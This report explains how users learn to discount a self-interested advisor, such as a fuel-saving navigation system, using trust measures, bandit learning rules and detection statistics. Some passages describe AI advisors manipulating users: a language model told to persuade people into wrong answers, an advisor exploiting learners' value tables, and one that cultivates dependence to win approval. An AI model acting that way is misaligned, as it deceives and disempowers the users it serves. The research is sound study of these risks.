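# How users learn to discount a self-interested AI advisor over repeated interactions

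## Advisors with interests of their own and users who learn

A self-interested advisor is a person or AI system that gives recommendations while pursuing a goal that only partly matches the user's. Over repeated interactions with the same advisor, the user gathers evidence about the advice and may follow it less. Psychologists have studied this process mostly with human advisors, while computer scientists have studied it mostly with software.

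Take a driver who commutes every working day and a navigation system that recommends a road each morning. The driver wants to arrive early, while the system's objective is low fuel consumption. Azaria, Gal and colleagues, in *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, turned this case into a game with four roads:

| Road | Average travel time (minutes) | Average fuel use (litres) |
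|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 84 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 52 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 64 | 6.0 |

Each working day is one round. The advisor observes the state of the world, here that day's travel time and fuel use on all four roads, and recommends a road. The driver, who cannot see the state, can follow the recommendation or pick another road. The driver's loss is the travel time in minutes, and the advisor's is the fuel used in litres. The driver then learns how long the chosen road took, but nothing about the other three. Azaria and colleagues let each round lead to another with probability 0.96, so a game lasts 25 rounds on average, about a month of commuting. Some papers on such games call the advisor the sender and the user the receiver.

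### How far the two goals agree

Road 2 is slower than road 1 and burns more fuel, so on an average day neither the advisor nor the driver wants it, and their goals overlap to that extent. They diverge over roads 1 and 3, where one choice saves the advisor 4 litres and the other saves the driver 20 minutes. Goals are opposed when every success for the advisor is a loss for the user. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, created that situation by instructing a language model to talk people into the wrong answer to a two-answer question. At the other extreme, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, designed a recommender that may never suggest an option it knows to be worse, in expectation, than what the user would get alone.

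Azaria and colleagues represent the advisor's self-interest as a selfishness weight w between 0 and 1. Their advisor recommends the road with the lowest value of (1 − w) × user's cost + w × advisor's cost, after dividing each cost by its average to make minutes and litres comparable. The advisor considers only the driver's time at w = 0 and only fuel at w = 1. With the figures in the table, and averages taken over the four roads, the formula picks road 3 for every w up to about 0.29 and road 1 for every w above that. On an average day, an advisor with w = 0.2 therefore gives the same advice as a selfless one. Its self-interest changes the recommendation only on days when the conflict between saving time and saving fuel is large enough.

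The interest need not belong to the system itself. A chatbot that promotes a sponsor's product serves the company that collects the sponsor's money.

Advice can be wrong for reasons other than self-interest. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a forecast as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and random error. Suppose the navigation system also announces travel times. Random error makes them too long one day and too short the next. An outdated map might make them too long on every road through one district, a bias unrelated to fuel. A self-interested system would understate the times on roads that save fuel. Averaging over many days removes the random error but leaves both kinds of bias. To tell them apart, the user has to check whether the errors correlate with the advisor's gain.

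### Trust and reliance

A driver who distrusts a navigation system may still follow all its directions because they have nothing better, so researchers distinguish trust from reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) follow the automation researchers Lee and See in defining trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the user's choices depend on the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction between accepting vulnerability to another party and acting on that party's advice.

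Stated trust and actual reliance do move together to some degree. Srinivasan and Thomason had medical doctors work through 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and report their trust after each one. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. But the connection is loose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so stated reliance accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. In a charitable donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisors more trustworthy than human ones but donated no differently after AI advice, human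 advice or no advice. Because neither kind of advice changed donations, the result may reveal more about donations than about trust, but it is still a reason not to infer reliance from a questionnaire. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, also favours measuring trust and reliance separately and checking stated intentions against what people do.

For numerical advice, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

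weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

One of Yaniv's sample questions is about the year the Suez Canal opened. The user's first estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. If the user then settles on 1885, the weight of advice is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or 0.27. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, 0.5 means the user settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means the user adopted the advice. The measure makes sense only when the final estimate lies between the other two, as it did in over 95 percent of Yaniv's cases.

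In that experiment, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. For each event, they then saw one estimate drawn at random from a pool of 50 that other students had given, and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy and never saw the right answers. Their mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. On the Suez question, giving the advice so little weight would have made the answer less accurate than averaging the two estimates, which gives 1867 or 1868, close to the canal's actual opening in 1869.

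Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had earlier found the same habit of giving advice less weight than one's own opinion, which they called egocentric discounting. They attribute it to people knowing the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advisor's. According to Yaniv's later summary of the work, participants responded to the quality of advice but discounted both good and poor advice.

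Whether this discounting is a mistake depends on the advisor. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on these experiments, notes that when the advisor is an expert, even giving the advice the same weight as one's own opinion is too little. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, defends discounting because trusting too readily can end very badly outside the laboratory, even though participants would earn more in the experiments if they took more advice. If that is right, people have some protection against self-interested advisors from the first round. But it may not extend to AI advisors. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on a language model's advice tended to start high and fell only once users saw evidence of errors.

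### Acceptance and coincidence

Choices among separate options, such as roads, have no midpoint, so researchers often measure the acceptance rate, which is the share of the user's choices that match the advice. This rate is easy to misread because a choice can match the advice by coincidence. For example, suppose a driver ignores the navigation system completely, taking road 3 on 70 percent of days and each of the other three roads on 10 percent. An advisor that recommends road 1 on 70 percent of days and each other road on 10 percent will match this driver 16 percent of the time (the two shares for each road multiplied together, then added across the four roads). A helpful advisor that favours road 3 to the same degree will match the driver 52 percent of the time. The helpful advisor's acceptance rate is more than three times as high, even though the driver relied on neither advisor.

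An acceptance rate therefore needs a comparison with chance agreement, which depends on what the user would have chosen anyway. With four roads, chance agreement is 25 percent only if the driver's unaided choices, or the recommendations, are spread evenly over the roads. Azaria and colleagues recorded 31.0 percent acceptance for an advisor concerned only with fuel, and 25 percent is the right baseline for that figure only if one of these conditions holds.

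*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice and discusses the same weakness in agreement counts. A person whose choice matches the AI's may have relied on it, or may have held the same view from the start. The usual remedy is to ask for the user's own choice before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. Researchers can then compute how often people drop their initial answer for the advisor's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

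An unsure user may switch answers by chance, without any advice. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the user's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected rate of chance switching therefore ranges from zero for a fully certain user to half for a user with no confidence. In their first experiment, users had little confidence on the final question, so the baseline averaged 40 percent. The language model persuaded users on 79 percent of those questions.

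None of these measures shows whether the user was right to follow the advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own choice and rejecting it when it is worse. With a self-interested advisor, that rarely means rejecting all advice. The thrifty road is sometimes also the fast one, and a driver who has switched the system off loses its traffic information.

### Learning from the roads one takes

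Statisticians and computer scientists call the driver's situation a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler chooses among several machines with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the machine just played. Similarly, the driver sees only the travel time of the road taken. Playing the machine with the best record earns money now, but trying another may reveal a better one.

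*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) points out that much work on recommender systems assumes users already know what they like. The bandit problem fits people who are still learning how good their options are. Azaria and colleagues treat following the advice, whatever it is, as an additional option. A driver choosing among four roads therefore has five options, each with its own record. If the driver takes road 1 on the system's recommendation and the trip lasts 75 minutes, the result counts towards the records of both road 1 and the advice. A driver who gives up on the system adds to the advice's record only on days when they happen to choose the road it recommends. A bad early run can therefore keep a user from following advice that has since improved.

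*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) applies the idea to users that are software agents and learn a value for each action. The paper calls a recommendation misaligned when it differs from the action the user has learned to value most, and treats misalignment as a measure of missing trust. In this report's terms, misalignment is closer to a measure of reliance, because it concerns what the user has learned to do.

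### Three ways to find out, and what repetition adds

The driver can discover the system's leaning from outcomes, from patterns in the advice, or from outside information.

Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they are noisy. Road 1 takes 20 minutes longer than road 3 on average, but daily times have a standard deviation of 14 minutes on road 1 and 16 on road 3, so a few slow mornings are weak evidence. In many settings, users never see the outcome. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, users followed an advisor that had always been wrong at least as readily as one that had always been right.

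A user can notice patterns in the advice without knowing arrival times. If a system recommends road 1 in both light and heavy traffic, on Mondays and on holidays, it is probably responding to something other than the driver's schedule. But the user needs some idea of what the advisor's interests might be to interpret the pattern.

Users can get outside information from a colleague who drives road 3, a rival navigation app, or a plain statement of the advisor's goal. Azaria and colleagues, for example, told participants that they and the agent had different goals. A second source can also change the advice it is meant to check. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an advisor that expects the user to consult a personal AI. The advisor shifts its recommendation in the opposite direction from the AI's, and the shift grows as consultation becomes more likely.

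Each round gives the user another observation of the advisor's behavior and gives the advisor a reputation to protect or use. Azaria and colleagues note that drivers may ignore later recommendations or turn the system off if the agent suggests routes that are far better for itself than for them. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. An advisor with many rounds ahead therefore has a reason to give good advice in most of them, which also makes the advisor's own goal harder to detect.

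Repetition can work against the user more directly. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) argues that a user who is free to ignore advice in a single exchange can gradually lose that freedom over a relationship. His example is again driving directions: the assistant is usually right, the user stops checking, and a year later the user can no longer work out the route alone. In his model, a share ε of behaviour follows the advice. After each round ε becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it up. In one worked example, the best policy for an advisor rewarded for the user's approval is to answer plainly in sessions of fifteen rounds and to cultivate reliance in sessions of sixteen, though the exact threshold is specific to that example. The model also has no term for bad outcomes,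 so ε changes in the same way however late the driver arrives, whereas a driver who kept a record of travel times could rely on the assistant less after a run of slow mornings.

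## Learning from outcomes whether to follow advice: the epsilon-greedy and softmax rules

In the model of Azaria and colleagues, a driver choosing among four roads estimates a cost for each road and a fifth cost for following the advice. More generally, a user with A possible actions has A + 1 options. Everything the user learns about the advisor goes into one number, the estimated cost of following its advice.

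The fifth record is useful even though following always means taking one of the four roads, because the advisor knows the day's traffic and the driver does not. If an advisor named the fastest road every morning, following would take less time on average than the 52 minutes of road 3, the fastest single road on average. An advisor designed only to save fuel mostly recommends roads 1 and 2. If it recommends road 1 on two days out of three and road 2 on the third, following takes about (72 + 72 + 84) / 3 = 76 minutes on average. The examples below use that figure.

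### Keeping the records

The simplest record is an average over all trips, which the driver can update without remembering each one:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest time − old estimate) / n

Here n is the number of trips recorded for that option, including the latest. Suppose the driver has followed the system twice, and both trips took 72 minutes. If the driver follows it again and the trip takes 84 minutes, the estimate for following rises by 12/3 = 4 minutes, to 76.

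Dividing by n makes each new trip count for less than the one before. After a hundred trips, even a very slow one barely moves the average. The alternative is a constant step size α between 0 and 1:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest time − old estimate)

With α = 0.2, the same 84-minute trip raises the estimate from 72 to 74.4 minutes, whether it is the third trip or the hundredth.

The model needs a starting estimate for each option the driver has never tried, and Azaria and colleagues give all options the same default value. This estimate is the only part of the model that could reflect a driver's prior opinion of navigation systems or a warning about this one.

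### Two choice rules

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the user takes the option with the lowest estimated cost, except in a share ε of rounds, when the choice is random. (This ε is unrelated to the one in Oberman's model.) In *Online and Scalable Model Selection with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the random draw covers all options, including the best one. On that definition, the probabilities are:

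P(option with the lowest estimate) = 1 − ε + ε/(A + 1)

P(any other option) = ε/(A + 1)

The softmax rule has no separate rounds for exploring. Every option has a probability that depends on its estimated cost C:

P(option i) = exp(−λCᵢ) / (sum of exp(−λCⱼ) over all A + 1 options)

The sensitivity λ determines how strongly differences in cost affect the choice. At λ = 0 all options are equally likely, and as λ grows the user gets closer to always choosing the one with the lowest cost. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) uses rewards instead of costs, and a "temperature" equal to 1/λ. For a driver with a sensitivity of 0.1 per minute, every seven minutes of extra travel time roughly halve an option's odds.

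An observer sees only which road the driver takes. The driver may have chosen road 1 for itself or because the system recommended it, so the two probabilities add up:

P(recommended road) = P(choosing that road for itself) + P(following the advisor)

Azaria and colleagues include this sum in the softmax formula by adding the term for following advice to the numerator for the recommended road. As a result, the driver in the model is more likely to take the recommended road than any other, even before any learning has happened. If all five estimates are equal, the driver takes the recommended road with a probability of 40 percent and each of the other three with a probability of 20 percent, whereas choosing at random would give each road 25 percent.

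In this model, advice also influences choices when it contains no information. If the system recommends road 1 every day, following the advisor always means taking road 1, but softmax counts the two as separate options. With settled estimates and λ = 0.1, the chance of taking road 1 rises from 9 percent without the advisor to 17 percent with it.

### Once the estimates have settled

After enough trips, each estimate is close to the option's true average. The two rules then give the following choices, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 per minute:

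| Option | Average time (minutes) | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 3 | 52 | 92% | 63.8% |
| Road 4 | 64 | 2% | 19.2% |
| Road 1 | 72 | 2% | 8.6% |
| Follow the advisor | 76 | 2% | 5.8% |
| Road 2 | 84 | 2% | 2.6% |

Under epsilon-greedy, the probability of following the advice is 0.1 divided by the five options, or 2 percent. Following is 24 minutes slower than road 3, so its softmax weight is exp(−2.4), or 0.091, compared with 1 for road 3. The five weights sum to 1.568, so the softmax probability of following is 0.091/1.568, or 5.8 percent.

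Acceptance rates are higher than these figures because some choices match the advice by coincidence. Once their behavior settles, the epsilon-greedy driver takes the recommended road on 4 percent of days and the softmax driver on 12 percent. A driver who knows nothing yet takes it on 40 percent. Azaria and colleagues recorded a rate between these settled and starting values, 31.0 percent, for their fuel-saving advisor. With about 25 rounds per game, most of their participants were probably still learning.

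The share of rounds in which an epsilon-greedy user follows the advice is proportional to ε, at 0.2 percent when ε = 0.01 and 4 percent when ε = 0.2. The softmax share changes more sharply with its sensitivity parameter. The driver follows the advice on 12 percent of days when sensitivity is halved to 0.05, and on fewer than 1 percent when it is doubled to 0.2.

### A step and a slide

The more important difference is how each rule responds to the quality of the advice. The table shows the settled share of rounds in which the driver follows, for advisors of different quality, with the four roads as before:

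| Average time when following (minutes) | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 92% | 43% |
| 53 | 2% | 38% |
| 64 | 2% | 17% |
| 76 | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.6% |

An epsilon-greedy driver drops an advisor that is one minute worse than the best road, and treats it the same as one that wastes 48 minutes a day. A softmax driver barely responds to the change from 51 to 53 minutes, and keeps following a mildly self-interested advisor on more than a third of days.

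The same contrast appears over time. Suppose a driver who has known the four roads for years installs a new navigation system and expects it to beat road 3 by four minutes, so the starting estimate for following it is 48 minutes. Each trip that follows its advice takes 76 minutes, and the driver updates the estimate with α = 0.2.

| Followed trips so far | Estimate for following (minutes) | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax |
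|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 92% | 50% |
| 1 | 53.6 | 2% | 37% |
| 2 | 58.1 | 2% | 27% |
| 3 | 61.7 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 | 66.8 | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | 73.0 | 2% | 8% |

The epsilon-greedy driver stops relying on the advisor after one bad trip. A driver with a higher initial opinion of the advisor stops later but just as abruptly, after two trips if the starting estimate is 40. The softmax driver's reliance declines a little with each trip. However, average reliance across a large group of epsilon-greedy users can also decline smoothly, because people with different starting estimates and different luck on the road stop relying on the advisor on different days. A gradual fall in a group's acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence for softmax.

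Starting estimates matter even more for a newcomer who doesn't know the roads either. Suppose this driver is epsilon-greedy, averages all trips equally and starts with an estimate of 40 minutes for each of the five options. If trips take their average times, every option turns out slower than 40 minutes, so the untried ones look better and the driver has usually tried all five within a week. After that, the driver favours road 3.

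A pessimistic newcomer, who starts with an estimate of 90 minutes for every option, can get stuck. Suppose the driver follows the system on the first day, and it recommends road 1. The trip takes 72 minutes, which improves the estimates for both "road 1" and "follow the advisor". The first time that following the advisor leads to road 2, the estimate for following gets worse, and road 1 now has the best estimate. Roads 3 and 4 are still estimated at 90 minutes, and the driver tries one of them only by a random draw, on 4 percent of days. The chance of trying neither in the next 25 days is 36 percent.

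During that time, the driver deliberately follows the advice on only 2 percent of days but takes the recommended road on 64 percent, because the system usually recommends road 1. So the advisor still gets most of the fuel savings even though it has lost its influence. A newcomer who uses the softmax rule and has the same history tries road 3 or 4 about one day in seven, and has only about a 2 percent chance of trying neither for 25 days.

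### How a bad trip fades

Counting all trips equally works well as long as nothing changes. A commuter might follow a good system on 100 trips averaging 50 minutes before an update makes it save fuel instead of time. The simple average would then exceed the 52 minutes of road 3 only after nine trips of 76 minutes. With a constant step of 0.2, the estimate would exceed 52 minutes after one such trip.

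The constant step is a form of recency weighting called exponential smoothing, in which each trip loses a fixed fraction of its weight with every later trip on the same record. Azaria and colleagues also tried a hyperbolic version that gives a trip k rounds ago a weight proportional to 1/k. The last trip then counts twice as much as the one before it and seven times as much as the one seven rounds ago. Their short-term-memory version averages only the last seven rounds, a common estimate of how many items people can hold in mind.

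The versions differ in how long a bad episode lasts. Suppose the driver follows the system every day, and the eleventh trip takes an hour longer than usual. That one trip adds the following number of minutes to the estimate for following (with the hyperbolic weights scaled to sum to 1):

| Later trips | Simple average | Constant step of 0.2 | Hyperbolic | Last seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
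| 0 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Hyperbolic weighting, which fitted the advised drivers best, produces the strongest first reaction. Most of that reaction fades within days, but a trace lasts longer than under the constant step. I scaled the weights for the table, but Azaria and colleagues did not scale them in their formula, so their totals grow with the number of rounds. The differences between the options also grow, which makes choices more decisive as the game goes on.

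All of this assumes that the driver keeps following the advice. If the bad trip makes the driver stop, the constant-step estimate stays at its bad value until the driver tries the advice again. In the hyperbolic and seven-round versions, each round without following enters the record at the default value. After seven such rounds, the seven-round driver's estimate is back where it started, so this driver may return to the advisor without having seen any new evidence about it.

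Recency weighting also appears in models that track trust directly. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) simulates drivers who update their trust in a routing system with a recency-weighted average, which it presents as a better description of people than Bayesian updating. Each stage counts as 1 if the driver accepted the recommendation and 0 if not, and the change in the driver's discomfort affects the step size. These drivers therefore record their own compliance, whereas those in Azaria and colleagues' work record travel times.

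### Software that learns a response to each recommendation

A user with A + 1 options can follow the advisor or disregard it, but can't learn to respond to a particular recommendation with a different action. For example, a driver couldn't learn to take road 3 whenever the advisor recommends road 2, even when that would be a good choice.

The software users in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* can learn such responses. They are Q-learners, programs that store a value for each combination of a situation and an action, and here the situation is the recommendation they receive. With four roads and four possible recommendations, a Q-learner would store 16 values instead of five. It looks up the row of values for today's recommendation, chooses a road from that row by the epsilon-greedy rule, and updates that road's value with a constant step. It has no built-in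 preference for the recommended road, so it follows a recommendation only if doing so has worked better than its other responses. If the recommendation never changes, it uses a single row and behaves as if there were no advisor.

The paper simulates these learners in a traffic problem called the Braess paradox. Drivers choose between two ordinary routes and a shortcut that tempts all of them. If everyone takes the shortcut, the trip takes 2 units of time, but if the drivers split evenly between the ordinary routes, it takes only 1.5. The advisor tries to minimize average travel time, which conflicts with each driver's immediate interest in taking the shortcut. In simulations with 100 to 900 learners and 10,000 rounds, an advisor with three possible recommendations did about as well as no advisor. When it could choose among 93 signals, most of which did not stand for any route, it brought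 traffic close to the optimum.

The advisor managed this by reading every learner's table of values. If a learner had come to take the upper route whenever the advisor recommended the lower one, the advisor could recommend the lower route to get the learner to take the upper. The paper calls it manipulative to knowingly give a recommendation that the user has learned not to follow. These learners have a low acceptance rate but still rely on the advice, because their choices depend heavily on it.

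The paper also tested an advisor that, whenever possible, gave a recommendation the learners had learned to follow. Agreement was much higher, but travel times generally improved less. However, this more straightforward advisor achieved the lowest travel times of all when the learners' initial values favoured a different route from the recommended one and they explored in more than 8 percent of rounds. No real advisor can read its users' minds as these could, so the results show the most that such steering could achieve.

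*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) lets the advisor learn too. The advisor recommends strong and weak students to an employer, who decides whether to hire them. It chooses how often to recommend each kind of student and keeps to that policy for 50 interactions. The employer sees both the policy and the recommendation, and learns from the results whether hiring is worthwhile. Both use a bandit rule that gives more weight to recent outcomes and a bonus to options they have tried less.

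The employer has much more information than the driver, who never sees the advisor's policy. But the employer has 252 values to learn, one for each combination of 63 possible policies, two recommendations and two decisions. Each run lasts 200,000 interactions, which would take a commuter who makes 250 trips a year 800 years. The 10,000 rounds of the traffic simulations would take the same commuter 40 years. What these programs eventually learn is therefore weak evidence of what a person would learn in a month.

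### How people choose

When people face bandit problems without an advisor, softmax describes their choices better than epsilon-greedy. In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006), 14 people chose repeatedly among four slot machines whose payoffs drifted over time. The paper compared three models of their choices: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with a bonus for uncertain options. Softmax fitted much better than epsilon-greedy, and the best-fitting bonus was close to zero. By the model's estimates, 36 percent of the choices went to a machine other than the one with the highest expected payoff. An epsilon-greedy player would have to choose at random almost half the time to pass over the best machine that often.

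Daumas, Zory and colleagues (2023), in *How does apathy impact exploration-exploitation decision-making in older patients with neurocognitive disorders?*, also found that softmax fit choices better than epsilon-greedy, in 46 older adults with mild cognitive disorders. In the task used by Daw and colleagues, payoffs drifted, which gave players a good reason to keep checking the other machines. People may explore less where payoffs are stable.

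In the commuting game, participants who received no advice averaged 64 minutes per trip. Azaria and colleagues' simulated drivers averaged 63.0 minutes with hyperbolic weighting and a softmax choice, but 57.7 minutes with epsilon-greedy, a poorer match for the participants. The comparison somewhat favors the hyperbolic model, because the researchers had fitted it to people's choices, including those of people without advice.

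Softmax doesn't fully account for people's choices either. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, models that track the uncertainty of each estimate consistently fitted people's choices better than models with a constant step size. Many models also add a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (2021) adds it to epsilon-greedy, and *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) adds it to softmax. A user with this tendency would be slow both to drop a bad advisor and to return to one that had improved.

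Some researchers use rules that don't require estimates. *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* includes win-stay, lose-shift, under which people tend to repeat a choice that was rewarded and abandon one that wasn't. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) still uses epsilon-greedy throughout, with softmax only as a check.

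None of these results shows that people keep a separate record for advice. The best evidence that they do comes from *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024). On each trial, the 153 participants chose between two cards, drawn from a set of four, and won either a dollar or nothing. On 60 percent of trials, a computer-generated teacher marked one card as its advice. On the rest, the computer picked a card for the teacher but kept it hidden, to measure how often participants would agree with the teacher by coincidence. Participants chose the teacher's card 66 percent of the time when they could see the advice and 48 percent when they couldn't.

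The model that fitted best uses softmax and constant-step learning, and gives following a learned value of its own. But following isn't a separate option here. Its value goes into the value of the recommended card:

value of recommended card = ω × card's own record + (1 − ω) × record of following + φ

The weight ω was about 0.7, so people relied more on their experience with the cards than on their experience with the teacher. The last term, φ, is a fixed bonus for recommended cards that doesn't depend on any outcome. It was about 0.2, on a scale where a win counts as 1. Both terms for advice improved the predictions, and leaving out the fixed bonus worsened them more than leaving out the record of following advice.

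The raw choices support the same conclusion. People favoured the recommended card on their first trial with a new teacher, before they could have learned anything about that teacher. After a win, they were more likely to repeat their last response to the advice, whether following or rejecting it, but only when the advice was visible. A win-stay, lose-shift rule would also produce this second pattern, so the evidence for a stored record comes mainly from the model comparison.

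If the fixed bonus is real, the settled figures of 2 and 6 percent are too low for people, because part of their reliance doesn't respond to outcomes. *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* suggests that a preference for following advice can last. Its 21 participants received a single recommendation before choosing repeatedly among four decks of cards. They took 41.5 percent of their cards from the recommended deck and 21.5 percent from another deck with identical payoffs, and the gap persisted to the end. A high starting estimate can't explain this, since experience would have corrected it. The paper's explanation is that people get extra satisfaction from outcomes they obtain by following advice.

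However, the advisors in both experiments had no hidden agenda. The teachers in Pereg and colleagues' experiment varied in accuracy and had no interests of their own, and the advisors in the other study had an incentive to help. Replacing the teacher with a lottery wheel weakened the effect of the advice, so the bonus may also be smaller for a source that people see as a machine.

### Bad advice from different causes

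Users who learn by these rules discover that following the advice leads to poor outcomes, but they don't learn the reason. Suppose a navigation system is designed to serve the driver, but an outdated map leads it to recommend the same roads as the fuel-saving system. Following either system takes 76 minutes, so an epsilon-greedy driver follows each on 2 percent of days and a softmax driver on 6 percent. Following a system that recommends roads at random takes 68 minutes on average. The softmax driver follows it on 12 percent of days because its advice, though useless, leads to shorter trips than the fuel-saving system's.

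The cause matters when circumstances change. A driver who understood that the system chooses routes to save fuel could predict its advice in an unfamiliar city, or trust it on days when the most fuel-efficient road is also the fastest. A driver who knew that the map was outdated would try the system again after an update. The record of 76 minutes supports none of these inferences. Azaria and colleagues told participants that the agent's goal differed from theirs, but this information could affect a user of the A + 1 kind only by changing the starting estimate.

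Some software users do form beliefs about their advisor. In *Learning to Trust* (2025), agents assign a probability to each of five levels of reliability for the source of their suggestions, and update these probabilities as suggestions arrive. Agents without such a model did well with good suggestions and badly with poor ones. But the five levels differ only in how closely the suggestions match the agent's best action. None describes an advisor that competently pursues a different goal, so an agent of this kind would judge the fuel-saving system unreliable.

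## How much evidence it takes to expose a biased advisor

Following the fuel-saving system's advice takes 24 minutes longer than taking road 3, and a driver who recorded both times would probably notice the difference within about a dozen trips. A less biased advisor is harder to detect because the delay it causes is small compared with daily variation in traffic.

Suppose the driver makes n trips on the system's advice and n trips on road 3, then compares the two averages. If single trips have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The driver also needs a threshold for suspicion. With a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, they will wrongly suspect a harmless advisor 5 percent of the time. To catch a harmful advisor 80 percent of the time, the true gap δ has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. Solving for n gives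 the standard formula for the number of rounds per option:

n = 2 × (z-alpha + z-beta)² × σ² / δ²

Here z-alpha is 1.645 and z-beta is 0.842. The table uses road 3's standard deviation of 16 minutes for both options.

| Average loss from following (minutes) | Rounds per option | Commuting days for both options | Time lost on the followed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 | 44 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 198 | 396 | 13 hours |
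| 1.2 | about 2,200 | about 4,400 | 44 hours |

A driver who already knows road 3's average from years of use needs only the followed trips, and half as many of them.

The last row describes an advisor that does as well as road 3 on nine mornings out of ten and delays the driver by 12 minutes on the tenth. An advisor with a low selfishness weight behaves similarly. Making the bias ten times rarer shrinks the average gap tenfold and multiplies the number of trips needed to detect it by a hundred. At 250 commuting days a year, the driver would need almost 18 years. By then the advisor would have added ten times as much travel time as one that was biased every day and got caught after 22 trips.

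A user has little hope of detecting rare bias by comparing overall averages. A driver who correctly guesses what the advisor is biased toward can do better by looking only at the mornings when that bias would affect the advice. If those are the mornings when the fastest road burns the most fuel, the driver can compare following the advice on them with not following it. The gap is then 12 minutes again, and 44 such mornings are enough. Collecting them still takes about 440 commuting days, but that is a tenth of the time the overall averages require.

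### Users who stop following also stop learning

The formula assumes that the driver keeps following the advice until the count is complete, which few people would do. Someone who drops the advice as soon as its record looks worse than road 3's will often drop good advice. For example, a helpful system's routes might average 48 minutes, four fewer than road 3, with the same standard deviation of 16. If travel times follow a bell curve, its route takes longer than 52 minutes on 40 percent of mornings. If the first morning is one of them, an epsilon-greedy driver with no earlier record of the system goes back to road 3.

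With ε = 0.1 and five options, the driver then retries the advice in 2 percent of rounds, or once in 50 on average, and has a 60 percent chance of not retrying it in the next 25 rounds. One retry may not be enough. If the unlucky first trip took 68 minutes and every later one takes 48, a driver who counts all trips equally needs five later trips before following the advice looks better than road 3 again. At one retry every 50 rounds, that takes about 250 rounds, or a year of commuting.

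If a poor system, whose routes average 56 minutes, instead starts with a lucky trip of 36, the driver follows it on 92 percent of days. Within about a week, the driver has made five more trips of 56 minutes, and the system's record is worse than road 3's. Undeserved distrust takes a year to correct, even though that first impression was also wrong by 20 minutes, because only a trusting driver keeps making the trips that could correct the mistake.

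These figures count only deliberate retries. A driver who also credits the advice for trips where their own choice happened to match it would forgive the helpful system sooner, especially if it often recommends road 3. But the driver learns nothing from those trips about the mornings when the system would have sent them somewhere better.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and novel ones. An unfamiliar AI advisor with variable results is both risky and novel. They also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but keeps learners longer with options that really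 are poor.

The softmax rule is one form of imprecise learning. A softmax driver with a sensitivity of 0.1 per minute and the same 68-minute first trip would still follow the advice in 12 percent of rounds at first, then more often as its record improved. The driver would complete the five corrective trips in about 20 rounds instead of 250.

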